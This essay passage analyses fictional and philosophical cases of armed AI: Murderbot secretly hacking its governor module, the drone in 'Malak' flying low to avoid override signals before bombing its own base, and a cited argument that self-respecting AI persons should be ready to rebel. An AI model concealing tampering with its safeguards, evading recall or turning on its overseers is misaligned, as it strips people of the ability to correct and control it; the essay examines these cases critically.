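Hogarth's lesson about the deer explains why the Giant feels able to go. Killing is bad, but dying isn't, so he can give up his own life to save others. He may also have hoped to survive. Earlier in the film a train smashed him to pieces, and the pieces crawled back together. Months after the explosion, Rogard sends Hogarth a single bolt, the only part anyone has found. One night it starts to move, and Hogarth lets it out of the window. The other parts are gathering on a glacier in Iceland around the Giant's head, which opens its eyes and smiles. Bird told Miller that the ending meant, in an abstract way, that souls don't die. It was also a small tribute to monster films that end by hinting that the monster is still alive.

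### Murderbot's governor module

Murderbot, the narrator of Martha Wells's *All Systems Red* (2017) and its sequels, knows without being told that it can choose. It is a SecUnit, a security guard made of machine parts and cloned human tissue, with guns in its arms. A company owns it and rents it out to protect survey teams on dangerous planets. Murderbot calls itself "it" and finds most humans exhausting.

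The company's main safeguard is the governor module in every SecUnit, which monitors whether the unit follows its orders and the company's rules. If the unit disobeys or moves too far from its clients, the module causes it pain and can eventually kill it. The module doesn't make the unit want to obey, so a SecUnit with a working module may like its clients or dream of strangling them. Its clients can't tell which from its quiet, armoured appearance.

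That is a serious flaw, because the owners can't tell from a unit's good behaviour what it would do without the module. The makers of the computers in "Golem XIV" tried instead to build in loyalty as a drive. If that method works, the machine stays loyal when nobody is watching, whereas a unit whose governor module breaks may have nothing else to restrain it.

Murderbot hacked its module and didn't tell anyone. At the beginning of *All Systems Red*, it says it could have become a mass murderer after that, but it discovered the entertainment channels instead. It has since spent around 35,000 hours, or about four years, watching serials and reading books. Its favourite is a long soap opera called *The Rise and Fall of Sanctuary Moon*. It gives no argument against killing people, only that it was busy with these shows and books.

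When a huge creature attacks two of Murderbot's clients, Murderbot climbs in after one of them and pulls her out. The other is in shock, so Murderbot opens its helmet to show him its face and talks to him gently until he can walk. This surprises the team, who had never seen it behave like that.

Later, another SecUnit forces a combat override module into the back of Murderbot's neck. This is worse than a governor module because it takes over the body instead of punishing disobedience. Murderbot realises that it will soon attack the people it is protecting and tells them to kill it. When they hesitate, it shoots itself in the chest. It survives because the team repairs it. The Giant learns what his reflex can do only after it has nearly killed Hogarth, whereas Murderbot has a few seconds' warning and uses them to disable its body before the module can control it.

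### The massacre it can't remember

Murderbot has reason to fear losing control, because some years earlier it took part in killing fifty-seven people at a mine. The company wiped its memory afterwards, but its human tissue kept fragments. It named itself after what it believes it did. When the survey team finds out, it explains that its old governor module had failed and that it hacked the new one so that this could never happen again. Murderbot thinks the module itself is dangerous, although the company treats an ungoverned SecUnit as the greatest possible danger.

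Murderbot isn't sure, though, because it can't remember the killings. It might have hacked the module first and killed the miners because it wanted to. The distinction between reflex and decision matters here too. If Murderbot had no control over its body, it was a victim as well as a weapon, but if it chose to kill, its quiet years of watching television don't show that it is safe.

TVOvermind's *Murderbot Season 2 Is Happening* describes the second book, *Artificial Condition* (2018), as Murderbot's search for the truth. ART, the highly intelligent AI of a research ship, helps Murderbot travel to the mine and pass for an augmented human. There Murderbot learns that a rival operation had sent malware to sabotage the mine. The malware infected the SecUnits, and they began to kill. The miners' other robots, which weren't built to fight, died trying to stop them. So Murderbot did not choose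 to kill, and the governor modules did not prevent the massacre.

This is a relief to Murderbot, but perhaps it shouldn't be completely relieved, because other software could do the same thing to it again, as the override module nearly did. The fact that it didn't mean to kill anyone is good evidence about its character, but weaker evidence about whether people are safe near it.

### Why it keeps doing the job

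At first Murderbot has a practical reason to keep working, since a SecUnit that stopped would attract attention and the company would take it apart. But this doesn't explain the risks it takes. In the short story "Compulsory" (2018), set soon after it frees itself, it leaves its post to save a miner who has fallen among machinery. An obedient unit would have stayed at its post, and Murderbot could have protected its secret more easily by occasionally letting a client die.

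After the first book, Murderbot doesn't need to pretend. Dr Mensah, the leader of the survey team, buys its freedom and offers it a home on her planet. It slips away on a cargo ship because it doesn't know what it wants and doesn't want kind people to decide for it. Soon it is guarding some young technologists who have a dangerous employer. It constantly complains about clients but keeps taking on more, because it is good at the work and likes some of these people, which it finds embarrassing. People often stay in jobs for the same reasons, even jobs they were first pushed into.

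Wells doesn't suggest that every SecUnit would turn out like Murderbot. In *Exit Strategy* (2018), Murderbot fights a combat model and offers to free it from its governor module. When Murderbot asks what it wants, the other machine says it wants to kill Murderbot. Removing a safeguard lets a machine act on its own wishes, which in this case are violent.

*Network Effect* (2020), the first full-length novel, has a happier case and the series' clearest example of a sentient weapon. Murderbot and ART copy Murderbot's mind and send the copy into an enemy's systems as killware, software designed to destroy other software. The copy knows its purpose from the start. On a captured ship, it finds a SecUnit called Three and gives it the means to disable its module, which wasn't part of the plan. Three does so and helps to rescue the human prisoners. The copy later destroys the hostile system that is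 holding the original Murderbot, and is destroyed in the process.

*Network Effect* won the Hugo, Nebula and Locus awards. Wells has continued the series with *Fugitive Telemetry* (2021), *System Collapse* (2023) and *Platform Decay* (2026), in which Murderbot volunteers for a rescue mission and has to look after children. The brothers Paul and Chris Weitz made the television version, which began on Apple's streaming service in May 2025 with Alexander Skarsgård as Murderbot. Its ten episodes adapt the first book but change the ending. According to TVOvermind, Murderbot loses its memory and gets a new governor module, and the survey team has to recover its memory and free it again. Murderbot needs its past back to be itself, unlike the Giant, who becomes gentle after forgetting his.

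*Murderbot Season 2 Is Coming* (Ryan, 2025) reported in July 2025 that Apple had renewed the series before the first season finished. In August 2026, while the second season was filming, Apple announced a much larger cast, with newcomers including Steve Buscemi, Wanda Sykes and Michael Sheen, in a press release carried by The Futon Critic, *Your First Look at the Cast of "Murderbot" Season 2* (2026). Apple had not announced a release date by November, but *Hitowy serial science fiction od Apple TV z terminem premiery drugiego sezonu* (Krajewski, 2026) reported that a new cast member had suggested summer 2027.

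### A deserter in Nicaragua

Robert Mason, who had written a memoir of his service in Vietnam, published the novel *Weapon* in 1989. Its hero is Solo, a humanoid robot that the US military builds to replace soldiers. Solo has a neural network that learns much as a brain does, and his designer knows that this could make him as hard to control as a person. To keep him loyal, the military teaches him a false history in which the United States is always right and won the Vietnam War. But when officers on a training exercise order him to shoot a man and tell him that the target is real, he refuses and won't fully explain why. Later he gets lost on another exercise, and some Nicaraguan villagers find him. They are afraid of him at first but come to rely on his protection while the military tries to get him back. Solo deserts the army but keeps fighting. The false history was a weaker control than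 the SecUnit's governor module, which still hurts after the SecUnit has understood it, because a lie stops working when its victim finds out, and the villagers had their own view of American power. A film version, *Solo*, followed in 1996.

### Human outsiders in metal?

All three machines behave a lot like people. The Giant acts like a lonely child, Solo like a conscientious soldier, and Murderbot like a shy employee who would rather be at home. Perhaps these are stories about human outsiders, told through robots. Lamb, in *The Iron Giant*, wonders why a robot from outer space would share the fairly modern human idea that people can make themselves what they want to be.

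Bird more or less accepts this. He told Miller that he wanted the Giant to be "emblematic of our own situation on Earth", because we don't know where we came from or why we are here either. The Quietus' *I Am Not A Gun* reports his view that the film really begins when Hogarth finds the Giant in pain and sees a being instead of a machine. If the Giant stands for us, his decision is weak evidence of what an alien war machine would do.

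As *AppleTV Sci-fi Hit Announces Production on Season 2* points out, many autistic and neurodivergent viewers recognise themselves in Murderbot's dislike of eye contact, its habit of hiding its face and its retreat into familiar programmes. That is a good reason to value the character, but it doesn't make Murderbot just a person with guns in its arms. Part of its brain is human tissue, which explains its human feelings, while the Giant's story has no such explanation. Murderbot also has problems that a shy human doesn't. Its owner can erase its memory, a stranger can plug in a device and take over its body, and its friends can copy its mind and send the copy to die.

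Wells answers the objection in *Exit Strategy*. Murderbot tells a member of the survey team that it doesn't want to be human. She warns it that many people won't understand, because they assume anything that looks human must want to become human. Murderbot thinks this assumption is the stupidest thing it has ever heard.

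## "Malak" (2010): a drone that changes sides without becoming conscious

Azrael, the combat drone in Watts's *Malak*, has none of Murderbot's opinions, favourite programmes or horror of eye contact. Watts introduces it as "smart but not awake". It wouldn't recognise itself in a mirror, doesn't know that it has a name, and feels no excitement or relief when it kills. It is still not conscious at the end of the story, when it flies at its own base with a nuclear bomb after its commanders have repeatedly ordered it to attack civilians.

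Peter Watts, a Canadian novelist and former marine biologist, wrote "Malak". Author Wars' *Malak* dates the story to 2010 and lists the anthology *Engineering Infinity* among its printings. The title is Arabic for "angel". In the story, the drones are angels and their base at Shindand in Afghanistan is Heaven. Opinio Juris' *International Law and Literature* (2012) points out that Azrael, the name of the main drone, is the angel of death.

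### What the software counts

Azrael sorts what it sees into friendly Green, neutral Blue and hostile Red. At first it can ignore the neutrals when it plans an attack. Then technicians install experimental code that slows its reflexes by about 430 milliseconds. From then on, every neutral it expects to kill and every protected building it expects to damage counts against the value of the target. During the installation, one technician grumbles that a killer with a conscience is just what they need, but Azrael registers the remark only as noise.

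At first Azrael only records its predictions. Before its next attack, it calculates that the harm to neutrals will outweigh the value of the targets, but attacks anyway. Afterwards it compares its prediction with what happened. It pools its data with three other drones that have the same software. After about two weeks the predictions are within 18 per cent of the actual harm and have stopped improving. That completes the test, and Azrael can now break off an attack.

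It first does so in the mountains, on its way to destroy a vehicle that is jamming radio signals. Half the people near the vehicle are neutral. Seven of the thirty-four in view are less than 120 centimetres tall, and others are lying in what is plainly a hospital tent. Azrael flies over without firing, although its wake knocks down the shelters, and reports unacceptable collateral damage. The base tells it to attack. It repeats its objection, receives an override and attacks.

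### What it learns from the overrides

The base overrules about half of Azrael's refusals to attack but never its decisions to attack. From this pattern, Azrael learns to hesitate before breaking off an attack but not before making one, so its commanders are gradually undoing the restraint their technicians installed.

Azrael also learns to associate civilian deaths with a sound. Unhurt people make complicated noises with an average frequency of 197 hertz, while the wounded make simpler wails that peak near 3,000 hertz. The wails are most common after strikes that kill many neutrals, which are mainly the strikes the base has forced on it. Azrael comes to treat the wails as a sign of failure, though nobody programmed it to. Watts writes that this is still only mathematics, but that it is now nearly right to say Azrael dislikes the sound.

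The technicians bring Azrael in for tests and are pleased with its answers. They don't look at how it reaches those answers, so they can't find the new aversion. They also take no notice when the friendly people around the drone change colour for a microsecond during one shutdown.

The aversion first visibly affects Azrael's behavior when it traces an enemy signal to a cave and sets fire to the people inside. Some of those who stagger out, burning and screaming, are child-sized. The software usually counts the badly wounded as dead before they fall silent, so Azrael calculates that killing them at once will stop the noise without adding to the civilian toll. It shoots them, and the base makes no comment. Azrael doesn't know that they are in pain, so it isn't acting out of pity, as a soldier might. It has learned to treat the screams as the problem rather than as a warning of one.

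### How the base turns hostile

The last battle takes place among two or three hundred neutrals, almost none of whom survive. Marut, one of the drones with the new software, is destroyed without firing a shot because it tries to break off and then hesitates in case of an override. Two drones without the software are undamaged. Azrael is damaged and keeps hearing wails after nobody is left to make them, and it fires into the ruins until the wailing stops.

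With its satellite link down, it runs through its rules again and again. They amount to this:

1. If the expected harm to neutrals exceeds the expected payoff, break off the attack, unless overridden.
2. Anyone who attacks six or more neutrals is hostile.
3. Azrael can't tell attacking from causing an attack, or from overriding a refusal to attack.
4. So anyone whose override leads to an attack on six or more neutrals is hostile.

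The first two are rules that somebody wrote, but the third is a limit on what the drone can distinguish. That limit is enough to make the drone classify Heaven as hostile.

Azrael's makers can still override it, but only if their signal reaches it. Over many missions it has never received a signal from a ground station while flying very low, so it flies home two metres above the ground, where, in Watts's words, "it is free to follow the rules." Unlike the missile in "Dreadnought", which had to judge whether a recall order was genuine, Azrael avoids receiving one. It picks the nuclear bomb because a smaller weapon might leave wounded people crying out. The story ends just before the explosion.

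Treating an override as an attack makes some sense, since courts can convict a commander who orders a massacre even if he never touches a weapon. But a guilty commander deserves a trial, and Azrael is about to kill everyone who works near him, including the technicians who tried to give it a conscience. Its rule doesn't distinguish between degrees of responsibility. The rule, read literally, should also have made Azrael hostile to itself, since Azrael fired the shots.

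### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that in one month a drone refuses ten strikes, each of which it expects to kill twelve neutrals. Its commanders accept five refusals and override five. The drone also makes ten strikes that it considers acceptable, and each kills one neutral. Enemy fighters kill twenty-eight. If every prediction is right, the month looks like this:

| Cause | Neutral deaths |
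|---|---|
| Five strikes after an override | 60 |
| Enemy fighters | 28 |
| Ten strikes the drone approved | 10 |

If the drone attributes deaths to whoever fired, it is itself the greatest danger, with seventy deaths, and should be grounded. If it attributes them to whoever determined whether a strike happened, the greatest danger is its own command, with more than twice as many deaths as the enemy.

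Suppose that bombing the base would stop the overrides but kill the 200 people in it and 300 in the town next door. Over six months, the overrides would kill 360 neutrals. If everyone counts, bombing the base kills 140 more people than it saves. But once the drone classifies the people in the base as Red, it counts only the 300 townspeople, and by its count bombing saves 60 more people than it kills. The result changes because the drone has reclassified those 200 people, not because it has learned anything new about the consequences.

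The table also leaves out lives saved. If each overridden strike stopped fighters who would have killed fifteen neutrals, the five overrides saved fifteen lives on balance, and the command isn't a source of harm. Azrael's rule about six neutrals doesn't account for lives saved. Its commanders may have had such reasons, but they never give any when they order it to attack again.

Even by the drone's own figures, the bomb isn't the best choice. Once out of radio range, Azrael could refuse every bad strike until it ran out of fuel, which would prevent all sixty deaths a month during that time without killing anybody. Watts also doesn't mention Azrael estimating the harm to the town beside Heaven, although it has learned to make such an estimate before its attacks. This omission makes it doubtful that Azrael is still trying to save civilians, and it may mainly be trying to prevent the sounds.

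### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had been working on a real design for restraining armed robots. Routledge, which published his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, describes the aim as an "artificial conscience". The law blog Opinio Juris, which later reviewed "Malak", recommended the book in *“Guilty Robots” in NYT Magazine Ideas 2009 Issue* (2009).

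Watts cites his sources for "Malak" in the two quotations that open the story. One comes from a 2008 report for the US Navy by Lin and colleagues, who wanted a machine that behaves better than human soldiers but didn't expect it to be infallible. The other is the US Department of Defense's statement that collateral damage is lawful if it isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. Watts doesn't name Arkin in the story or in his remarks about it to Lightspeed Magazine's *Author Spotlight*. However, the story mentions "ethical architecture", which Communications of the ACM reports as Arkin's description of his own project, so Watts may well have known of it.

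The governor itself is a checkpoint between the part of a robot that proposes to fire and the weapon. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into statements, such as that the target is near a hospital.
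2. It checks these against a list of prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules for the mission. If any prohibition applies, the robot can't fire.
3. It checks whether the mission's rules oblige the robot to attack this target. If they don't, it can't fire either.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the one that does least harm to civilians while still destroying the target. It then compares that harm with the target's importance on a scale from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, and one at level 5 justifies a great deal.

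The researchers tried this in a simulation. In one test, an aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor found a place to drop a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The program applied its rules in these tests, but the results give little evidence of whether it would work in a war, because the weapon data were hypothetical and the design assumes that the robot can accurately tell soldiers from civilians.

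Arkin's governor, as he and his colleagues describe it, would not have turned on its base, because it can block or alter an attack that the rest of the robot proposes but can't add anybody to the list of targets. In Azrael, the record of who has harmed civilians also determines who is an enemy, and the revolt depends on that connection. The governor also forbids the robot to hit a hospital, whereas Azrael weighs harm to a hospital against the value of the target and could attack if the target were valuable enough.

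Arkin proposed using something like Azrael's aversion in real robots. Lemonodor's blog post *Ethics in Lethal Robots* (2008) reproduces his summary of an earlier report, which proposes "affective functions" to adjust a robot's behaviour after it has acted unethically. Arkin's engineers would choose what the robot reacted to, whereas Azrael develops its aversion by itself and nobody looks for it. The post opens with two lines from *Dark Star*, including the advice to teach the bomb phenomenology.

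"Malak" is a better criticism of how people might use such a system. Arkin and colleagues let operators override some constraints but require two people to approve changes to those that come from the laws of war. Azrael's base only has to repeat an order. The drone's warning is accurate each time, but its commanders have learned to treat it as a formality.

### Does Azrael choose?

Watts told Lightspeed that Azrael "never 'rebels' per se", because he wanted to avoid the cliché of a machine that rises above its program, though he does credit it with "a sort of moral agency". His later story "Collateral" (2014) reaches a similar end with a heroine who, unlike Azrael, is conscious. Schotland's *Out of the Loop* describes her as Becker, a soldier with machine parts who kills eight students in a fishing boat and feels terrible about it. The army removes her guilt. She then murders a sympathetic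 journalist, expecting the scandal to discredit the programme that made her. Watts considers both Becker and Azrael perfectly ethical by the end, meaning that they follow the calculation that saves the most lives, although this is a generous view of Azrael given what happens in the town.

Schotland reads "Collateral" as a warning against letting machines make the final decision to kill. "Malak" supports that warning less clearly, because for most of the story civilians would have been safer if the humans had not intervened. Schotland also cites Nicholas Mull's argument that an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions "are in fact not decisions" but calculations. That description fits Azrael, but the WOPR in *WarGames* also calculates outcomes, and most viewers feel that it decides something.

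Azrael isn't self-aware, so it doesn't meet the conditions that the other weapons meet. The story has no persuasion scene either, because Azrael understands no human language. If its commanders had good reasons for the overrides, they couldn't have explained them to it. It is still useful as a comparison, because someone who saw only its radio messages would see a weapon that objected to killing civilians, obeyed under protest and finally turned on the people giving the orders. In another story that would be proof that the machine had become conscious, but Azrael does it without self-awareness. A writer who credits a weapon's refusal to self-awareness therefore needs to show what the awareness contributed.

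The shooting outside the cave suggests that Azrael spares people only when killing them would lower its score, since those children no longer affected the score. Unlike Azrael, the robot in *The Iron Giant* understands when something bad has happened to someone else. He is upset about a dead deer that he had no part in killing.

Watts makes it easy to forget that the drone isn't conscious. Towards the end he writes that Azrael "fears" the bomb may not be enough, and in the last lines he calls the drone "she" instead of "it". He is probably showing how readily we assume a mind when behaviour seems to require one, since shortly before this he repeats that the drone still wouldn't recognise itself in a mirror, though he may be hinting that it has become conscious.

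Years later, in an interview in *First Contact, Consciousness, and Artificial Intelligence* (McLaughlin, 2024), Watts discussed a theory that consciousness comes from felt needs such as hunger and fear. If the theory is right, he said, a conscious machine would have its own agenda, and the way to avoid that is not to build one. Azrael has no needs and no wish to survive, so it would not be conscious under this theory, but its makers would still have a nuclear bomb coming towards them.

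## Can a made thing have a will of its own?

Azrael, the drone in "Malak", can't think about its rules, so it makes no sense to ask whether it agrees with them. A self-aware weapon might agree with its purpose or reject it. But the people who gave it that purpose may also have given it the feelings it uses to judge it, so even its agreement could be their work. Philosophers have discussed this problem using the examples of God, drug addicts and robot servants, and their arguments apply quite well to bombs.

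### The paper-knife

Jean-Paul Sartre (1946), in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, starts with a paper-knife, whose maker already knows what it is for and how to produce it. Sartre calls this purpose and method the knife's essence, and says that it comes before the knife's existence. He thinks most believers picture God as a similar artisan, who knows exactly what he is creating when he makes a person. As an atheist, Sartre concludes that nobody planned human beings before they existed, and that a person exists first and only later becomes something in particular through what he does.

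This seems to put weapons in the same class as the paper-knife, since their makers know what they are for. But Sartre also counts two Christians, Karl Jaspers and Gabriel Marcel, as existentialists who share his belief that existence comes first. If their position is consistent, a person can have a maker and still not have a fixed essence. A plan only shows what the planner wanted. Parents may have a child to take over the farm, and the child may become a dentist. The paper-knife can't reject its maker's plan because it can't consider it. A weapon that can question its purpose is in the child's position, at least in this respect.

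The missile in the *Voyager* episode "Warhead" is a good test case because it wakes with no memory and takes itself for an injured person. From its own point of view, it exists before it has a purpose. Then it remembers that it is a bomb. For Sartre, this wouldn't settle what it should do. He says that people are "condemned" to be free because they did not create themselves and yet are responsible for everything they do. He doesn't accept even a powerful passion as an excuse, so he probably wouldn't accept a missile's programming as one either.

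Sartre also discusses a problem very like the one the missile faces when it receives its recall order. When an angel tells Abraham to sacrifice his son, Abraham has to decide whether it is really an angel, and no sign can prove it to him. Similarly, the missile can't hold its commanders wholly responsible for its standing down, because it had to decide that the message came from them.

All this assumes that the missile is free, and Sartre gives us no way to find out whether it is. He denies that anything determines what people do. But an engineer who could read the missile's program might be able to predict its answer to Kim, the officer who pleads with it, and then it is hard to see what calling the missile free in Sartre's sense would mean. An account of freedom that allows for built-in desires would help.

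### A bomb that is glad to be a bomb

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished two kinds of desire in his 1971 essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as explode. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt is most interested in second-order volitions, which are wishes for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A man who wants his wish to work to prevail over his wish to sleep has a second-order volition.

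Frankfurt calls a creature without second-order volitions a wanton. It may reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

He describes three drug addicts with irresistible cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always loses his struggle against it. The wanton addict takes the drug without caring whether he wants to want it. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to bring it back if it began to fade.

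Suppose engineers build a bomb with an irresistible desire to explode. If the bomb hates this desire, it is like the unwilling addict, and it explodes against its will. If it has no attitude to the desire, it is a wanton. Bomb 20 in *Dark Star* may be one, since nobody asks it whether it likes wanting to explode. If the bomb is glad to have the desire and would restore it if it weakened, the bomb is like the willing addict.

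Frankfurt argues that the willing addict's will isn't free, because he would act on his craving whether or not he approved of it. But he takes the drug freely, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on, and he may be morally responsible for taking it. The contented bomb would likewise explode freely and might deserve the blame, although it could not have wanted anything else.

Frankfurt's account has an odd consequence for Myers's reluctant weapon, which tried to learn to hate humans so that it could kill them. Its scruples kept it from having the will it wanted, so the insult that ended its reluctance made it freer. Frankfurt could accept this, since he says that second-order volitions needn't be moral and that a person may form them capriciously.

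A more serious difficulty is that the engineers could install the gladness along with the desire. Watson raises this in his introduction to the anthology, pointing out that the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that engineers people to enjoy their assigned lives, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. It would be strange to call them examples of freedom. Giving the bomb a third-order desire wouldn't help, because the engineers could install that as well.

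The usual reply is that people don't choose their starting desires either. A child doesn't decide to like sugar or to care what his mother thinks, and other people teach him most of the standards he later uses to judge those desires. If we had to choose a desire for it to be ours, we would have no desires of our own.

In a footnote, Frankfurt imagines that somebody else deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He thinks both of them may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. He compares them to two people who, unaware of each other, flick separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would turn on the light. Both are fully responsible for the light going on, though neither is solely responsible.

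The reply shows that an unchosen desire can still be one's own. But there is a difference between the child and the bomb. The child's desires come from many sources and often conflict. He is greedy but also wants friends, so he has a reason to examine his greed. The bomb's engineers matched its feelings to its purpose so that it would never have such a reason. Its contentment is therefore poor evidence that it would still want to explode if it knew about anything else. (Some parents try to raise their children in much the same way, so the difference is one of degree.)

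Watson distinguishes wanting something from thinking it worthwhile. A mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby sees no value in doing so. He argues that a second-order desire is just another desire and has no special authority unless the person identifies with it. On his view, we should ask the bomb what is good about exploding. Hactar had an excellent reason for sabotaging his first bomb, but could offer little more than a sense of failure as his reason for building the second.

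### Designing people who want to serve

Even if a contented weapon acts freely, it might be wrong to make one. The American philosopher Steve Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, defends designing people who want to be our servants. He imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic, which builds a person to almost any specification when somebody presses a button. He works up to the controversial buttons gradually:

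1. Pressing the button for an ordinary baby seems no worse than using in vitro fertilisation and a surrogate mother.
2. Making a robot with the same kind of mind is no worse, because a person's moral standing doesn't depend on what she is made of.
3. Making somebody who dislikes tobacco or loves mathematics doesn't rob her of freedom. Evolution might produce such people one day, and the machine could produce an exact duplicate of one. It would be strange if the duplicate were less free than the original.
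4. The same is true of somebody who loves helping people more than anything else.
5. It is also true of somebody who loves doing laundry.

Petersen insists that these people must be able to reflect on their desires. Gandhi reasoned himself out of acting on his hunger, and one of them who loves doing laundry might reason herself out of doing it. It would then be wrong to make her continue. Until then, she is pursuing her own aims as well as ours, so we aren't treating her merely as a tool.

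It is also hard to say who has been wronged. If we had pressed the button for a sculptor instead, the laundry-lover would never have existed, so she wouldn't have had a more fulfilling life. Philosophers call this the nonidentity problem. Petersen admits that something about his conclusion still feels "ethically fishy", but he doesn't trust the feeling, since people have often had similar feelings about those who were different from them.

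Petersen objects to designing a person who strongly desires to kill, or who craves tasks that are dangerous to her. Designing most sentient bombs would violate both rules. Giving somebody a desire to kill is clearly wrong because she may act on it. The ban on dangerous cravings fits less well with the rest of his argument. A bomb that explodes happily after a week can't complain that we should have given it a longer life, since a bomb with different desires would have been somebody else. Petersen also thinks that we may add worthwhile lives to the world even if they aren't the best possible ones. He therefore needs an objection to designing self-destructive bombs that doesn't depend on harm to the bomb.

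In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) discuss a talking cow from Douglas Adams that recommends its own rump to diners and looks forward to killing itself for their dinner. They stipulate that the cow has a mind as good as the diners', yet it values its life less than one meal. They think the cow lacks self-respect, and they blame its designers for this. They conclude that an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should be built to appreciate its own worth.

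They make the same complaint about an AI soldier they call Disposable Comrade. It is as funny and compassionate as the humans in its platoon, and it talks about seeing its loved ones after the war. But its makers have permanently programmed it to sacrifice itself to prevent even a small risk to a human comrade. It would throw itself in front of a truck that had a 5 per cent chance of killing one. At that rate, about twenty of these soldiers would die for every human life they saved, and they would be proud to do it and call it honour.

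Schwitzgebel and Garza find their third example, Sun Probe, much harder. Its makers build it in orbit, and its first thought is to dive into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission. They make it conscious so that it can revise its theories and adjust its instruments on the way down without waiting for instructions. It will feel immense pleasure as it dissolves. It knows that engineers gave it these values, and it approves of the values.

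Sun Probe doesn't obviously lack self-respect. A human scientist might think the same discoveries worth dying for, and Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that they see something beautiful in a creature so well suited to its task. They object to its history, which they contrast with that of Second Probe. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, gradually decides to become a solar scientist and eventually makes the same dive for the same reasons. By then the two probes might differ only in their memories, but Second Probe's choice is more fully its own because it has had time to consider other ways of living. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose that an AI able to reflect on its values as people do should have a proper opportunity to explore them and perhaps change them.

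Freddy, the talking bomb in *Solar Crisis*, makes almost the same journey as Sun Probe, but for a better reason: his explosion will save everybody on Earth. That cause is worth dying for, so his willingness doesn't show a lack of self-respect. But a fair opportunity to reconsider must include a chance to refuse, which the crew can hardly risk giving him. Schwitzgebel and Garza offer their policies as guidelines with exceptions, and saving humanity would presumably justify one.

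Petersen could bring up his duplicates again. Suppose the engineers gave Sun Probe false memories of a childhood and a long period of reflection, as Dick's aliens gave the robot in "Impostor" a human past. Its mind could then be exactly like Second Probe's. If Schwitzgebel and Garza are right, it would still be less free, because the childhood and the reflection never happened. This is awkward but not absurd, since a patient who falsely remembers agreeing to an operation hasn't agreed to it.

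Schwitzgebel takes a harder line in a later paper, *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (2025). He argues that making a class of delighted AI servants would be ethically equivalent to creating "a race of self-abnegating slaves". He also thinks that self-respecting persons should be ready to rebel, even violently, if others oppress them badly enough. That readiness is more alarming in an armed AI than in a domestic servant.

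Schwitzgebel and Garza had already conceded that an AI free to reject our values would be less useful and more dangerous, and that it might be wise never to build one. They suggest instead building something simple enough that we needn't worry about its interests. For weapons, this is the better choice. The homing missile in *Dr. Strangelove* has no life to lose, and nobody has to worry that it will disobey.

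### Who would answer for the weapon?

If somebody built a self-governing weapon anyway, it might commit a crime. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI, that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine understood the situation and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners was too expensive or that it wanted revenge for its robot comrades. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge. Sparrow argues as follows:

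1. A war can be just only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. We owe this to the people we kill and to their families.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for this attack unless they were negligent. A machine that learns from experience will make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commanding officer can't either. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that shells will go astray, but this weapon picks its own targets, and his orders don't determine which ones.
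4. The machine can't answer for the attack because nobody can punish it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that would fill us with remorse if the offender turned out to be innocent.
5. So nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and it is wrong to send such a weapon to war.

Sparrow uses "autonomous" to mean that a machine acts on ends it has in some sense chosen, which is more than operational autonomy. He allows that a machine could in principle suffer in the right way, although he doubts that any ever will. Such a machine would be a person, and its destruction would matter as much as a soldier's death, so sending it into battle would no longer spare us any losses.

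Murderbot nearly meets this condition. It fears that it chose to kill the fifty-seven people at the mine, and if it did, blaming it would make sense. A bomb can't be punished after it explodes, but neither can a suicide bomber, and we still blame him. Sparrow requires only that punishing the machine be conceivable.

Colossus fits Sparrow's argument better. It kills thousands of people whom its designer, Forbin, never meant to harm and whom the President never told it to attack. It sits behind a radioactive moat and shows no sign of being able to suffer. Yet it would be strange not to hold the two men responsible. They deliberately built a machine that nobody could overrule and gave it the missiles. They didn't choose the victims, but a man who releases a tiger in a school doesn't choose which child it attacks either. Sparrow could answer that this makes them guilty of recklessness, and that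 nobody has yet answered for the killings themselves, including the decision to let the missile through to the Siberian town.

Sparrow also assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Frankfurt's light-switch example suggests that two people can each be fully responsible for the same event. If so, a weapon could be guilty and the officer who sent it could still be to blame. But the officer is to blame only if he has done something wrong himself, such as ignoring signs that the weapon was likely to murder prisoners.

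Michael Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks Sparrow's weapon is incoherent because it is supposed to make real decisions without being responsible for them. Sparrow's best answer is his comparison with child soldiers. A young child with a rifle does decide whom to shoot, but is too young to answer for it. The comparison also causes trouble for Sparrow, because we clearly blame the adults who armed the child, even though they don't control every shot.

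Bryson (2010) opposes treating robots as people. She argues that we own them completely and determine their goals, either directly or by specifying how they acquire their intelligence, and that humanising them leads us to misplace responsibility. Her argument fits Colossus well, since it pursues the goal its makers gave it. Golem XIV is a harder case because it abandoned its makers' goals, although Bryson could still blame the people who set up a process they couldn't control.

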